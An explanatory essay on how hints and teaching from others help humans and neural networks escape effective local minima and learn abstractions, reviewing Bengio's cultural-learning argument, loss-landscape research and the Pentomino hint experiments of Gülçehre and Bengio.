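# How hints, labels and demonstrations from other people help learners reach abstractions they would rarely find alone

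## Learning alone and learning with help: the terms needed

People, animals and machines learn partly from their own attempts and partly from others who already know. The help may be a name for something, a worked step, a demonstration, or a good choice of what to study first. Few doubt that such help speeds up learning. A much stronger claim is that some concepts are so hard to reach by gradual improvement that most learners would never find them alone. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defended a claim of this kind in *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012), arguing that other people's hints get learners past bad solutions.

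*Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) shows the weaker effect in Frostbite, an old Atari video game with ice floes, fish and birds. The researchers recruited players online and told them little beyond which keys they could use. The 71 people who got no further help averaged 356 points in their first game. Another 72 first read the original instruction manual, which mostly explains the objects on the screen and the goal, and averaged 1,848. A further 72 first watched an 86-second video of a fairly good player and averaged 1,144. People who watched the video might have simply copied the player, but people who read the manual couldn't have, so the researchers suspect that players used the help to build a mental model of the game's rules. General knowledge about birds and fish made no detectable difference, since 63 other players who saw the animals blurred averaged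 417.

In Frostbite, help saved learners about five minutes, roughly the time people without it took to reach 1,000 points. An unaided learner (one that gets its own experience and the final outcome of its attempts, but no signal from anyone who already has the concept) can still learn to play Frostbite, but more slowly. In the commentary *Avoiding frostbite*, Tessler, Goodman and Frank (2017) argue that learning from others offers more than speed. They write that, combined with language, it is "a gateway to abstract and unobservable information", and that over generations it lets people learn things no individual could learn in a lifetime. Testing such a claim requires defining what it means for a learner to be stuck, and machine learning has the clearest vocabulary for this.

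### Loss, gradient descent and getting stuck

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", through layers of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Adjustable numbers called parameters set how strongly each unit affects the next. The strengths of the connections between nerve cells play a similar role in the brain, and Bengio puts their number at around 100 trillion. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the learner is.

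The usual method is gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the parameters, each in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − αg

Here θ stands for all the parameters. The gradient g is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that show how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. The learning rate α is a small number that sets the length of the step, and the minus sign makes the step go in the direction that lowers the loss.

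Suppose a learner has a single parameter, θ, and always answers with θ times the input. For the input 2 the correct answer is 6, so θ should be 3. If θ starts at 1, the learner answers 2, which is off by 4. The loss is the square of the error, so it is 16, and its slope is −16. With a step size of α = 0.05, the new θ is 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8, and the loss drops to 5.76. Another step takes θ to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. The steps shrink as the slope flattens, and θ approaches 3.

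The procedure uses only the slope at the current point, so it takes no account of the loss further away. This does no harm when there is one parameter and the loss is bowl-shaped. But with many layers the loss is more like a mountain range, and a learner that only steps downhill can end in a high valley. The bottom of such a valley is a local minimum, where no small change to the parameters lowers the loss, even if a much better setting exists elsewhere.

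In practice, researchers see only that training has stopped making progress, and they can rarely verify why. Bengio therefore uses the term "effective local minimum" for a state where training stalls although a much better solution exists, whatever the mathematical reason. This caution about the cause is justified. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) found in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* that small networks often drift into long, almost flat channels, where two units come to respond to the same input pattern while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The loss is still falling there, but so slowly that the spot looks like a local minimum unless someone inspects it closely. On average, these channels were about as good as the ordinary minima that other runs reached. To conclude from a stall that a learner has missed something, researchers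 therefore also have to show that a better solution existed.

A low loss can also be misleading. A student who memorises last year's exam answers makes no errors on that exam but may fail this year's. Training error is the error on examples the learner has already practised on. Generalisation error is the error on new examples, and it is usually what matters. The two can differ greatly when examples are few, but they converge when examples never run out, since each one is new when it arrives. Bengio's claim concerns minima of generalisation error, because a brain meets an endless stream of new examples.

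### From edges to the Riemann integral

Some concepts are easy to compute from raw input. An edge in an image is a place where light meets dark, and a single layer of neurons can detect it. Corners and short curves take one or two more layers. A handwritten 4 is harder because it may be large, small, tilted or off to one side, but geometry still describes those changes well.

The concept "human", by contrast, covers images with almost no pixels in common, such as a face in close-up, a crowd seen from the air and a stick figure. Bengio's more abstract example is "Riemann integral", which defines the area under a curve as the limit of the total area of ever thinner rectangles. A shaded graph, a line of symbols or a question about how far a car has travelled at varying speed may all bring it to mind. Nobody knows how to describe, in terms of patterns of light and sound, what all these situations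 share.

An abstraction here is a concept whose instances look or sound very different from one another, so that recognising it takes several steps of processing. Concepts can therefore be more or less abstract. Abstractions might be hard to learn alone because each step is useful only if the other steps already work, and at the start of training none of them do.

### Kinds of help

A trainee doctor learning to read chest X-rays without help would look at films, treat patients and see who recovered. A more experienced colleague could help in several ways.

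The colleague might give each film a label, which is a name or category such as "pneumonia". Or the colleague might supply an intermediate target, which is the correct answer for a step on the way to the final one, such as "there is fluid at the base of the left lung". Researchers often call this a hint, in the narrow sense. A demonstration is a complete or partial performance of the task, so here the colleague would read a film from start to finish while the trainee watched. The colleague could also create a curriculum by choosing the order of the films, with plain cases before confusing ones. Finally, each practice film might come with the surgeon's report on what was found in the chest. That report is privileged information, which is extra information about an example that is available in training but not when the learner later works alone.

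The same sentence can serve in more than one of these roles. "Fluid at the left base" is an intermediate target if the trainee has to produce it and the colleague corrects the attempt, but it is privileged information if the trainee only reads it beside the film. The Frostbite manual mostly labeled the things on the screen, though it also stated the goal.

Not every kind of help works for every learner. Human teachers commonly present examples in a chosen order, but Mi and Summerfield (2026) note in *Human curriculum learning of a cue combination task* that standard deep networks rarely benefit from such ordering.

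### Three explanations of why help works

The learner's examples might already contain all the information needed, and help might simply make the search for the pattern easier. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, came close to isolating this effect. They showed people cartoon eggs that changed the length of a stick, and asked for the rule. The rule was to multiply the number of segments in the stick by the number of stripes on the egg, then subtract the number of spots on the egg. Everyone saw the same six examples, with all six on view at the end. One group saw the three easy ones first, in which only the stripes mattered, and 37.8% of them stated the true rule, compared with 6% of those who saw the harder three first. Most of the second group had invented a complicated theory by the halfway point, and half of those who had then kept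 or embellished it when they saw the easy examples.

If help only makes the search easier, the unaided learner already has enough information, so unlimited examples won't help it. A better method would, and so would trying every possible setting of the parameters, given enough time. Unlimited time with the same method will help if the learner is only slow, as in one of the nearly flat channels, but not if it is truly stuck.

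Help might instead add information, in which case the predictions are reversed. Unlimited time with the same examples is useless because they don't contain the missing fact, but unlimited new examples close the gap if experience can reveal that fact. Frostbite players soon discover what the birds do by playing, but nobody can learn that English speakers call dogs "dogs" just by watching dogs. Added information can also be less obvious than a stated fact. Shafto, Goodman and Frank (2012), in *Learning From Others*, point out that most models of learning treat examples as randomly collected, whereas a teacher picks them for a reason, and a learner who knows this can infer more from the same example. Even the order of Zhao's eggs could give a little information to a learner who suspected that a teacher had arranged them.

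The remaining possibility is that help directs attention. Pointing at something, for example, narrows what the learner has to consider without stating any fact about it. If help works this way, an unaided learner with unlimited examples, or unlimited time to review old ones, should eventually catch up, provided the relevant experiences keep coming whatever the learner does. Learners who choose their own experiences may never look in the right place, and bad advice can keep them from doing so. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) had people play unfamiliar video games and gave some of them written advice from an earlier player. Advice cut the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25. But one player, wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous, avoided them completely for the first three rounds, while others touched them about five times on average.

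These explanations overlap, and attention is the hardest of them to pin down, since pointing at the right feature also shortens the search. Still, it is possible to pull some of the strands apart. Colas and colleagues built a computer model of their players that weighs candidate theories T of a game's rules against experience E and advice L:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

In words, a theory is more credible if it was likely to produce what the player saw, if someone who believed it was likely to write this advice, and if it is simple. The term P(L | T) treats advice as evidence, or information. The model also uses advice to help with the search, by deciding which new theories to try, because a game with only five kinds of object allows more than 10²⁰ theories and the model holds just 20 at a time. When the researchers removed the search part but kept the evidence part, the model's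 score for speed and success of learning, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.058. The evidence part alone still beat learning from experience alone by 0.030. So in this model, at least, guiding the search mattered more than the evidence did. With unlimited computing power, guiding the search wouldn't help, because the model could check every theory.

### Keeping the learner fixed

These predictions mean little if the helped learner differs from the unaided one in other ways. In the Atari study, the best machine learner available had still not matched people at Frostbite after 920 hours of play. Tsividis and colleagues themselves call some such comparisons unfair, because people start with a working visual system and the machine has to learn to see from scratch. The gap therefore can't be attributed to human culture alone. Comparing people who had the manual with people who didn't avoids this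 problem, because both groups could already see.

Experiments on machines can be controlled much more tightly. In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) trained the same network, with the same loss and procedure, starting either from random parameters or from pre-trained ones. In pre-training, each layer first learned regularities in images of digits without any labels. No other person supplied a hint, so the experiment is a model of how to test help rather than a case of it. For networks with two hidden layers, pre-training cut the error on new images from 1.77% to 1.37%. To test whether the sizes of the pre-trained parameters explained this gain, the researchers drew fresh random parameters with the same spread of sizes, which destroyed the way the parameters fitted together. The error was 1.69%, so most of the benefit was lost.

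They also looked at the training error, the error on the practice examples, which helps to distinguish the explanations. Pre-training should lower this error if it eased the search, but should help mainly on new examples if it worked like added information, nudging the network towards solutions that generalise. With a limited set of images, the results for the deeper networks favoured the added-information explanation. With 10 million images, the pre-trained network did better on the practice examples too, and its advantage did not shrink as the number of examples grew. Both findings are what we would expect if pre-training eased the search.

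Holding the learner fixed also helps identify an effective local minimum. If a network stalls at a high loss without help, and an identical network reaches a low loss with help, then the unaided network also had the capacity for the good solution, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain why it stalled.

It does not settle whether the help carried information, because testing that requires giving both groups the same examples. The examples matched in Zhao's experiment but not in Mi and Summerfield's, where people learned to predict sun or rain from shapes on a screen. One group trained mostly on single shapes, while the other saw three at once. The single-shape group did better later, even on sets of three, which it had practised less. But seeing one shape followed by rain also gives more information about that shape than seeing three together, so the group may have done better because the search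 was easier, because the evidence was clearer, or both. Their design is stricter in other ways. They assigned people to the groups at random, since nobody can learn the same thing for the first time twice. In one experiment, they also gave both groups a fresh set of shapes afterwards to check that neither was just trying harder. The final test came without feedback, so the scores reflected what people had kept from training.

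## Bengio's argument that other people's hints get learners past bad solutions

Bengio's argument begins with a single brain and extends to society. A brain learns through many small improvements, so it can get stuck at a poor solution. This is more likely when what it has to learn takes many steps of processing, as abstractions do. A person learning alone will therefore seldom find an abstraction, but signals from someone who already has the concept can guide them to it. Bengio calls almost all of these claims hypotheses, and some have much better support than others.

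### Why a lone learner would get stuck

Bengio's argument assumes that a brain improves some internal measure of success. This measure combines rewards such as food with how well the brain predicts what it will see and hear next. Synapses, the connections between nerve cells, change only gradually. Bengio takes this as the main reason to think that brains learn by local descent, making small adjustments that on average improve the measure, as gradient descent does.

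Sudden insights seem to contradict this. Bengio answers that the pattern of active nerve cells can jump from one interpretation to another in less than a second, while the synaptic changes involved in learning take minutes, hours or days.

The evidence that local descent gets stuck comes from artificial networks, mainly from the digit-reading experiments of Erhan and colleagues. They trained 50 networks that started from random parameters and 50 that started from pre-trained ones. They compared the networks' answers to the test images at every stage of training, rather than their parameters, because two networks can behave identically with their units in a different order. They then drew a map that places networks with similar answers close together.

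Networks of the same kind moved together across this map for about seven passes through the training images, then spread out, and no two finished in the same place. Bengio infers that there must be a huge number of places to get stuck. The pre-trained networks finished in a separate region with better solutions. None of the networks that started from random weights reached it, so Bengio concludes that chance alone doesn't seem to lead there. Fifty runs are too few to show this, because if one run in a hundred reached the better region, there would still be about a 60% chance that none of the 50 did.

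The evidence on depth is stronger, because Erhan and colleagues used 400 random starts for each number of layers. Without pre-training, the error on new images rose once a network had more than two hidden layers, very bad results became more common, and networks with five hidden layers failed to train at all. With pre-training, the error kept falling up to four layers. Even with a nearly endless supply of distorted digits to train on, networks with three hidden layers and no pre-training did worse than networks with one.

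The researchers suggest that the lower layers have to supply what the upper layers will need, while the upper layers have to make good use of what the lower ones will supply. The upper layers can do this easily once the lower ones are in their final state, but at the start neither set of layers is in its final state.

To connect depth with abstraction, Bengio points to proofs that, for certain families of functions, a network with too few layers needs exponentially more units than a deeper one. A programmer who couldn't write subroutines would similarly have to repeat the same instructions wherever the program needed them. The visual cortex probably has between five and ten levels, and the cells further from the eye seem to respond to more complex things. This evidence is suggestive, but nobody has shown that the concepts "human" or "Riemann integral" are among the functions the proofs cover.

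### How words can train a listener's brain

Bengio proposes that one person can pass on a concept to another indirectly, by talking about something they both perceive. People can't copy synapses from one brain to another, because there are far too many and the strength of each makes sense only alongside the others in the same brain.

Suppose an adult and a child are looking at a bat in a barn. The sight activates the adult's concept of a mammal, and the adult says "mammal". The child's brain constantly predicts what it will sense, so it also predicts the word from the sight of the bat. At first the child expects "bird". The error slightly changes the child's synapses, which makes the right word a little more likely next time. The same thing happens with a mouse, a whale and a cow. No simple visual feature predicts the word in all these cases, so the child's higher-level representations gradually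 come to respond to something close to the adult's concept. The adult passes on only a few bits of information each time, and the child's synapses don't need to resemble the adult's.

Bengio's claim is that this changes what the learner is trying to minimise. In simplified form, the child's loss becomes

L(θ) = L_scene(θ) + β L_words(θ)

where L_scene measures how badly the child predicts the rest of the world, L_words measures how badly the child predicts what people say, and β is the weight that the child's brain gives to people's words. At a local minimum of L_scene the slope of that term is zero, so a lone learner stays put. But if the learner still predicts the words badly, L_words will usually have a slope there, and the learner starts to move again. A small β merely shifts the bottom of the valley, while a large enough β can remove the valley altogether. Bengio suggests that attention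 and affection raise this weight, as when children listen especially closely to their parents.

The equation also suggests that the child will keep the ability without the adult's help if the words have led to a better local minimum of L_scene, because ordinary experience will then maintain it. If the new solution is good only for predicting words, nothing will maintain it once the adult stops talking.

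Learners can also get hints without speech. When an adult animal gives an alarm call at the sight of a predator, the call is a label that its young can learn to predict. Pointing shows which object a name belongs to. But language lets people describe a danger that isn't present, so they can give the listener practice examples on demand.

Large language models learn in a similar way. They are trained to predict the next piece of text that people wrote, and their errors shape all their layers without anyone copying a brain. In Bengio's scheme the listener also perceives what the words are about, so models trained on captioned images are a closer match. The resemblance doesn't show that children learn mainly by predicting words, or that these models would have missed the same concepts without human text. Testing the second claim would require comparing them with similar models trained on equally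 rich experience that contained no human words. Human text is also full of facts, so we can't tell from the models' success how much of the benefit comes from an easier search.

### Who found it first?

Someone had to be the first to find a concept, even one that hardly anyone can find alone. Bengio treats a population as a parallel search, in which brains start from different places and a few happen to start where small improvements lead to a good solution.

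Suppose each person has a one-in-a-million chance of finding some idea in their lifetime. Among ten million people, about ten would be expected to find it, and the chance that nobody does is only about 1 in 22,000. So someone can find an idea that almost nobody would find alone, and teaching then spreads it to everyone else.

However, a larger population speeds up this kind of search only in proportion to its size. Bengio doubts that this is enough, given how many poor solutions there are, and thinks the larger gain comes from combining ideas. Sexual reproduction combines genes in a similar way, so a child may inherit good genes for eyes from one parent and good genes for ears from the other, a combination neither parent had.

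Suppose an idea has two parts, and one person in a thousand finds each part. If the two discoveries are independent, one person in a million finds both, so among a million people working alone, we would expect about one to find the whole idea. If people share what they find, a few thousand are enough, because different people can find the two parts. The table gives the number of people needed for a 90% chance that somebody ends up with the whole idea.

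| Parts in the idea | One person must find every part | People exchange parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| 2 | 2.3 million | 3,000 |
| 3 | 2.3 billion | 3,400 |

Sharing produces the exponential speed-up that Bengio has in mind, because each extra part multiplies the number of lone searchers needed by a thousand but adds only a few hundred people to the group that shares.

The speed-up depends on each part being useful, or at least recognisable, by itself. A sharp stone point is useful on a spear before anyone has invented the bow. Half the code to a combination lock opens nothing, so whoever finds it can't tell it from a wrong guess and has no reason to pass it on. To find an idea like that, the group again needs about a million people, or has to try enormous numbers of useless-looking pairs. Bengio concedes that an idea's value depends on the other ideas around it, so real cultures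 won't achieve the full speed-up. But individual learning helps too, because someone who combines two half-working ideas can adjust them until they fit.

### Discovery and education in a one-neuron model

In *A Minimal Model of the Interaction of Social and Individual learning*, Cox and Adams (2020) simulate learners that teach each other before anyone knows which of them is right. They call learning directly from observations "discovery" and learning from another's discoveries "education". Each learner is a single artificial neuron that receives two numbers at a time, both mixtures of two hidden signals. It has to adjust its connections until its output follows one of the signals. The task resembles picking out a voice from two microphones that each record a mix of the voice and background noise.

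In the simplest version, every learner eventually succeeds. The researchers then let changes meant for one connection leak slightly into the other, as they think happens in real synapses. With a moderate leak, learning can also stop at a second point, where the neuron's output follows neither signal. A learner that starts too close to this point ends up there, no matter how much data it gets.

Without the leak, a student trained to match the output of a teacher that already had the right solution learned about ten times faster than it did alone. With the leak, a student taught this way reached the right solution instead of staying at the wrong one. The inputs contained everything needed to find the right solution, since learners with luckier starting points found it without help. As Bengio proposed, the teacher got a learner to the right solution when more data would not have.

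The benefit disappeared when Cox and Adams treated all the learners alike. They started one neuron at the right solution and another at the wrong one, and let each switch at random between learning alone and learning from the other. The pair always ended up agreeing on the right solution when there was little leak, on the wrong one when there was a lot, and on either one at levels in between. Groups of four also converged on a single answer, and when there was no leak they took about 1.5 times as long to find it as neurons working alone.

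Cox and Adams think that Bengio's proposal might have the same problem, because talking spreads mistakes as readily as discoveries if the teachers are still learning. Their remedy is for groups to test ideas and reward the ones that work. Bengio gives this some weight, writing that listeners keep track of who is credible and that science checks ideas by experiment, but his proposal depends heavily on this selection. In the arithmetic above, people somehow recognise a correct part when they see one, which the neurons had no way of doing.

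### Valleys or mountain passes?

The best-known objection to Bengio's argument comes from a paper he co-wrote two years later. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argue in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that the main obstacle for large networks is saddle points rather than local minima. A saddle point is like a mountain pass, where the ground rises on two sides and falls away in front and behind. The ground is level at the centre, so the slope there doesn't indicate which way to go.

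Saddle points become more common as the number of parameters grows. At a local minimum, the loss must curve upwards in every direction. If each direction independently had a 50% chance of curving upwards, a level point would be a minimum one time in four with two parameters, but about once in 10³⁰ with a hundred. This is a rough picture, because directions in a real network aren't independent. Theory about random surfaces leads to a similar conclusion, and also implies that the few true minima tend to be nearly as good as the best one. Dauphin and colleagues checked part of this on small networks trained on shrunken images and found, as predicted, that level points with higher error had more downhill directions.

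A learner can leave a saddle point, but it may take a very long time. If v is its distance from the pass along a downhill direction, and λ is the curvature in that direction, each step of gradient descent changes the distance to

v ← (1 − αλ)v

where λ is negative because the ground curves downwards. Take a learning rate α of 0.05 and a learner that starts 0.001 from the pass. If λ is −1, each step multiplies the distance by 1.05, and the learner is a full unit away after about 142 steps. If λ is −0.001, the same journey takes about 138,000 steps. Anyone watching the loss would think for most of that time that the learner had reached a minimum.

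Researchers have not ruled out true local minima. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that for certain deep networks every local minimum is as good as the best, but the proof assumes a kind of statistical independence. According to Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, such assumptions remain unverified for the networks used in practice. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) gives examples of datasets that create very poor minima. Erhan and colleagues had also looked for saddle points around their trained networks. The loss rose like the side of a bowl in all seven directions they tried, but a network has many thousands of directions.

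The distinction between local minima and saddle points is mostly a matter of wording for Bengio's argument. The term "effective local minimum" covers both kinds of stall, and the 2012 paper already allowed for places that a more powerful method could escape. The distinction does change the prediction about time, since a learner near a saddle point can eventually get away. This may make no difference to a person if the plateau takes longer than a lifetime to cross.

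The claim that deeper networks get stuck more can also apply to saddle points. Huang and Deng explain that networks with more than three layers can have saddle points with no downward curvature, so the descent begins even more gently than in the example above. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) cites evidence that training can end at such points in practice.

Learning can be hard even without bad minima, as Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) show in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*. They studied a simplified relative of neural networks that combines its inputs step by step along the branches of a tree, and proved that from any imperfect setting of the parameters there is a path to a lower loss that never goes uphill. Yet the same model can represent rules that gradient descent can't learn in any feasible number of steps, such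 as whether an odd number of switches are on. The loss is very flat around a half-learned solution to this problem. With n switches, it falls at most roughly as the distance moved raised to the power n/2. With 20 switches, moving a tenth of a unit would lower the loss by something like a ten-billionth.

Later work also changes what it means that no two runs ended in the same place. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, confirmed that different random starts lead to networks that behave differently. But Huang and Deng describe winding paths of low loss that connect separately trained solutions. The different end points may therefore be equally good places in one large valley rather than separate traps.

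### Better learners, self-made hints and inborn structure

Later progress in training deep networks also casts doubt on Bengio's conclusion. By the mid-2010s, researchers were training networks with more than a hundred layers from random starting parameters, without pre-training. They chose the size of the starting parameters more carefully, kept the activity in each layer within a steady range (normalisation), and added skip connections, which let signals bypass some of the layers. So the five-layer digit networks failed largely because of the methods of the time. If evolution has given brains equally good methods, depth alone gives little reason to expect a person learning alone to get stuck. Bengio has no evidence that brains are more like the networks of 2010 than like those of 2016.

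Better methods don't remove every difficulty. Gradient descent in ordinary neural networks also fails to learn the hard rules in Furman and colleagues' work, for the same mathematical reason. No one yet knows whether any human abstraction resembles those rules, and much of Bengio's case depends on the answer.

The pre-training experiments are also weaker evidence for culture because they had no teacher. A lone learner did better by producing its own intermediate signals from the images, and a brain that constantly predicts its sensory input could presumably do the same. Bengio's defenders could reply that such signals capture whatever varies most in the input, which may not be what the concept depends on. Erhan and colleagues found that pre-training made networks with small layers worse, perhaps because the few features they had room for weren't the ones that distinguish the digits. A teacher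 who says "mammal" draws attention to a feature that matters, even if it is hard to notice.

Bengio's argument also assumes that the brain learns by local descent, making small changes that follow the slope of some measure of success. Synapses could change in small steps without following any such slope. People can also try out very different explanations in thought, keep the most promising one and practise it until it sticks. Their synapses would still change gradually, but their search would not be confined to small steps. Bengio accepts that this kind of thinking can help learning, but does not say how often it would free a lone learner from a bad solution.

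Finally, some abstractions may come from the genes. Bengio notes that newborns can already detect simple faces, and that networks with suitable wiring can recognise simple objects reasonably well even when the parameters in their lower layers are random. This limits the argument to concepts too recent for evolution to have built in, such as the Riemann integral. Even then, inborn structure could help a learner partly work out such a concept, so we can't tell from a concept's age alone how hard it is to find without help.

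### The tests Bengio proposed

Bengio suggested ways to test most of these steps. Researchers could look for chemical or electrical signs of reward in the brain and check whether they increase with practice. Evidence that synapses stay fairly stable would support the idea that learning happens in small steps, but not the idea that it follows a slope. If abstractions need deeper processing, people should take longer to recognise more abstract concepts.

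Testing whether people get stuck alone is much harder, because raising a child without guidance would be unethical. Bengio considered raising an ape with a warm human carer who never taught it anything, even by example, and then seeing whether it could survive in the wild as well as others of its species. An orangutan would be the best choice because it is solitary and would suffer less from the lack of company. But the experiment would provide little evidence about concepts that no ape has, and the animal would also lack plain facts, such as which fruits are safe to eat.

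Bengio pointed to schooling and to children who grew up without human contact as ways to test the effect of guidance. The tests should measure how well people make decisions in new situations, since a test of school knowledge would only show that pupils remember their lessons. Children who grew up in isolation have usually also suffered hunger, neglect or abuse, so their difficulties can't be attributed to missing hints alone.

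Computer simulations avoid these problems. Bengio proposed letting a population of artificial learners describe what they see to one another, then comparing its best member with the best of an equally large group of isolated learners. This comparison is fair because the isolated group also gets many chances to be lucky. Researchers later used chains of learners to study a related question about skills. Bengio also proposed testing whether hints from another agent get a network past a point where it stalls, and he soon helped to try this with a task about matching small shapes.

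## A shape-matching task that networks failed without hints

Pentominoes are shapes made of five equal squares joined edge to edge, like Tetris pieces with one extra square. In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) used them to build a task that tests whether hints can help a neural network learn a concept it fails to learn without them. They released the first version of the paper in 2013, before some of today's standard training methods existed, and later work with those methods changed how the results are interpreted.

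### Three shapes and one question

Each image is a black-and-white grid of 64 × 64 pixels, divided into 64 blocks of 8 × 8. Three blocks each contain a pentomino of one of ten kinds, and the rest are empty. Each pentomino is centred in its block and can appear at two sizes and in four orientations. The task is to decide whether all three are the same kind, regardless of size and orientation. Mirror images count as different kinds. Guessing gives an error rate of about 50%.

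A single pixel carries little information about the answer, because three matching shapes can be of any kind and in any blocks. The learner has to recognise the shapes and then compare them, and neither step helps much without the other. A network that compares the wrong features does no better than chance, so its errors provide little information about which features are right.

Gülçehre and Bengio used a network in two parts. The lower part processes each block separately with the same parameters and produces 11 numbers per block, enough for one per kind of shape and one for "empty". The upper part takes all 704 numbers and outputs yes or no. In the version with hints, the researchers first trained the lower part on an intermediate target, naming the shape in each block, and then trained the upper part on the final answers. In the version without hints, they trained both parts together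 on the final answers alone. With this end-to-end training, the network had to learn its own use for the 11 numbers.

The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on new images, for three sizes of training set.

| Learner | 20,000 images | 40,000 images | 80,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part network with hints | 30.7 | 3.1 | 0.01 |
| Two-part network without hints | 48.6 | 36.0 | 12.4 |
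| Larger two-part network without hints | – | – | 6.7 |
| Two-part network with unsupervised pre-training | 49.7–50.3 | 49.7–49.8 | 49.7 |
| Six standard methods | 48.6–50.2 | 49.4–50.5 | 49.0–50.1 |

With 80,000 images, the hinted network made about one mistake in 10,000 and the unhinted one about one in eight. The hinted network still needed many examples, and did badly with 20,000 images. Gülçehre and Bengio tried 120 combinations of settings for the unhinted network, and needed a larger hidden layer and extensive further tuning to bring its error down to 6.7%.

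The six standard methods, which included decision trees, nearest-neighbour matching and an ordinary convolutional network (the usual design for images), all performed close to chance. Gülçehre and Bengio conclude that general-purpose methods could not beat chance at all, which is slightly too strong. In their own results, a network with an unusual kind of unit and no built-in knowledge of the blocks reduced its error to 31.85% with 80,000 images.

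### Where the difficulty lay

Unsupervised pre-training had helped deep networks read handwritten digits in experiments by Erhan and colleagues, but it failed on this task. One pre-trained model had learned the shapes so well that all 100 samples it generated were valid pentominoes. The network built on it eventually made no errors on its training images, yet did no better than chance on new ones. Learning what pentominoes look like evidently wasn't enough for the network to learn which of them count as the same.

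The other pre-training results are harder to interpret. Gülçehre and Bengio found that the two-part network did no better than chance unless they added a standardisation layer, which rescales the lower part's outputs so that each has an average of zero and a similar spread. Most of the pre-trained networks lacked this layer, which may be why they failed.

To find the source of the difficulty, the researchers also replaced the pixels with codes. When each block's code directly gave the kind of shape, a simple network solved the task perfectly after very few passes through the images. They then gave each of the 80 combinations of kind, size and orientation its own code, so the network had to learn which eight codes stood for each kind. One type of network still got 22.5% of new examples wrong. Another stayed at chance for about 120 rounds of training, then solved the task completely.

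Recognising the shapes was easy too. When the lower part of the network was given the shapes' names, it learned to recognise them perfectly in a single pass through 40,000 images. Each half of the task was easy by itself, and the difficulty came from having to learn both from only the final answer.

### An easier search or extra information?

On all three training sets, the unhinted network in the second row of the table ended with no errors on its practice images. But its solution didn't carry over to new images, and more training on the same ones would have corrected little. Hints helped by favouring the right solution over the many wrong ones that fitted the practice images equally well, so they seem to have added information.

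The hints certainly contained more information than the answers. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit. There are 41,664 ways to choose three blocks out of 64, and 10³ ways to assign kinds to the three shapes, so a full description of which shape sits where carries up to

log₂(41,664 × 10³) ≈ 25 bits

The true figure is somewhat lower, because about half of the images have three matching shapes. But the images and answers already contained much of this information. A block can contain only 80 different pictures of a shape, and every image with the answer "yes" shows that three of them are of the same shape. A learner that knew it had to sort these pictures into groups could finish after a few hundred "yes" images. The smallest training set had about 10,000 images, but nothing in the training without hints directed the network to look for groups.

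Gülçehre and Bengio also trained an unhinted network on 1,046,000 fresh images, each used only once, so memorising old images couldn't help. It still got 27.5% of new images wrong. The hinted network received a similar amount of outside information, about a million bits, from 40,000 images with 25 bits of hints each, and its error was 3.1%. Bits aren't all equally useful, but the gap suggests that hints did more than add information. An ordinary network with three hidden layers also failed to improve, even on its practice images, when the researchers gave it up to 320,000 examples instead of 40,000.

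However, the run on fresh images may have been too short. Gülçehre and Bengio describe training the unhinted network for twenty passes over 80,000 images, or 1.6 million presentations, and its error was 12.4%. The network with fresh images received only about two-thirds as many presentations. The two networks differed in other ways too, but with more training, the error on fresh images could well have fallen below 27.5%. The researchers conclude that hints did both things. More images lowered the error, so extra data can provide part of the benefit, but a million images didn't lower it as far as hints did with far fewer.

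In one experiment, a network trained with hints for one pass through the 40,000 images, then without them for 60 more. After the first pass its error on new images was 39%, slightly worse than the 36.0% that the unhinted network had reached by the end of its training. But by pass 18 it made no errors on either practice images or new ones. An identical network trained without the hinted first pass never generalised as well.

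The two networks had similar scores, but only one could reach a perfect solution by training on the final answers alone. It kept improving after the hints stopped, as Bengio's argument predicts when a hint brings a learner to a state that ordinary experience can maintain. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the role of search, because the network's parameters still held what the hints had taught it about shapes.

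In another version, the researchers gave hints throughout but gradually reduced their weight:

L = λ L_hints + (1 − λ) L_answer

Here L_hints measures errors in naming the shapes, L_answer measures errors in the final answer, and λ falls from 1 to 0.1 over 10,000 steps. The hinted network's training loss fell faster, while the unhinted network increasingly overfitted its training images.

### Better training methods take the place of hints

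Gülçehre and Bengio asked whether a network without hints would find the perfect solution if given more time or a different design. In *Mollifying Networks* (2016), Gulcehre, Moczulski and colleagues made progress on this by first adding so much noise that each layer did little more than copy its input, which made the loss bowl-shaped, with a single minimum. They then reduced the noise until the original problem returned, while training followed the minimum as it moved. On 80,000 Pentomino images, this cut the error of a general-purpose six-layer network from 30.5% to just under 25%.

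Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, then solved the task with a network that received no hints and had no built-in division into blocks. It had five small layers and about 98.5% fewer parameters than Gülçehre and Bengio's large network. With 486,000 training images it made no errors on new ones, and with the original 80,000 its error rate was 1%.

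Ramapuram and Webb credit four general techniques. Two of them, batch normalisation and Xavier initialisation (a rule for choosing the starting parameters), are among the methods that had made very deep networks trainable. The others are exponential linear units, which still pass on a signal when their input is negative, where many other units output zero, and the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Three of the four date from 2014 or 2015, after the first Pentomino results. Unlike hints, which only someone who already has the concept can give, these techniques contain nothing about shapes or sameness, so their inventors didn't need to have the concept that the network was to learn.

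When Ramapuram and Webb rebuilt the original design and trained it for more than 1,000 passes, it also began to make progress. It had probably been on a long plateau, like those that occur near a saddle point.

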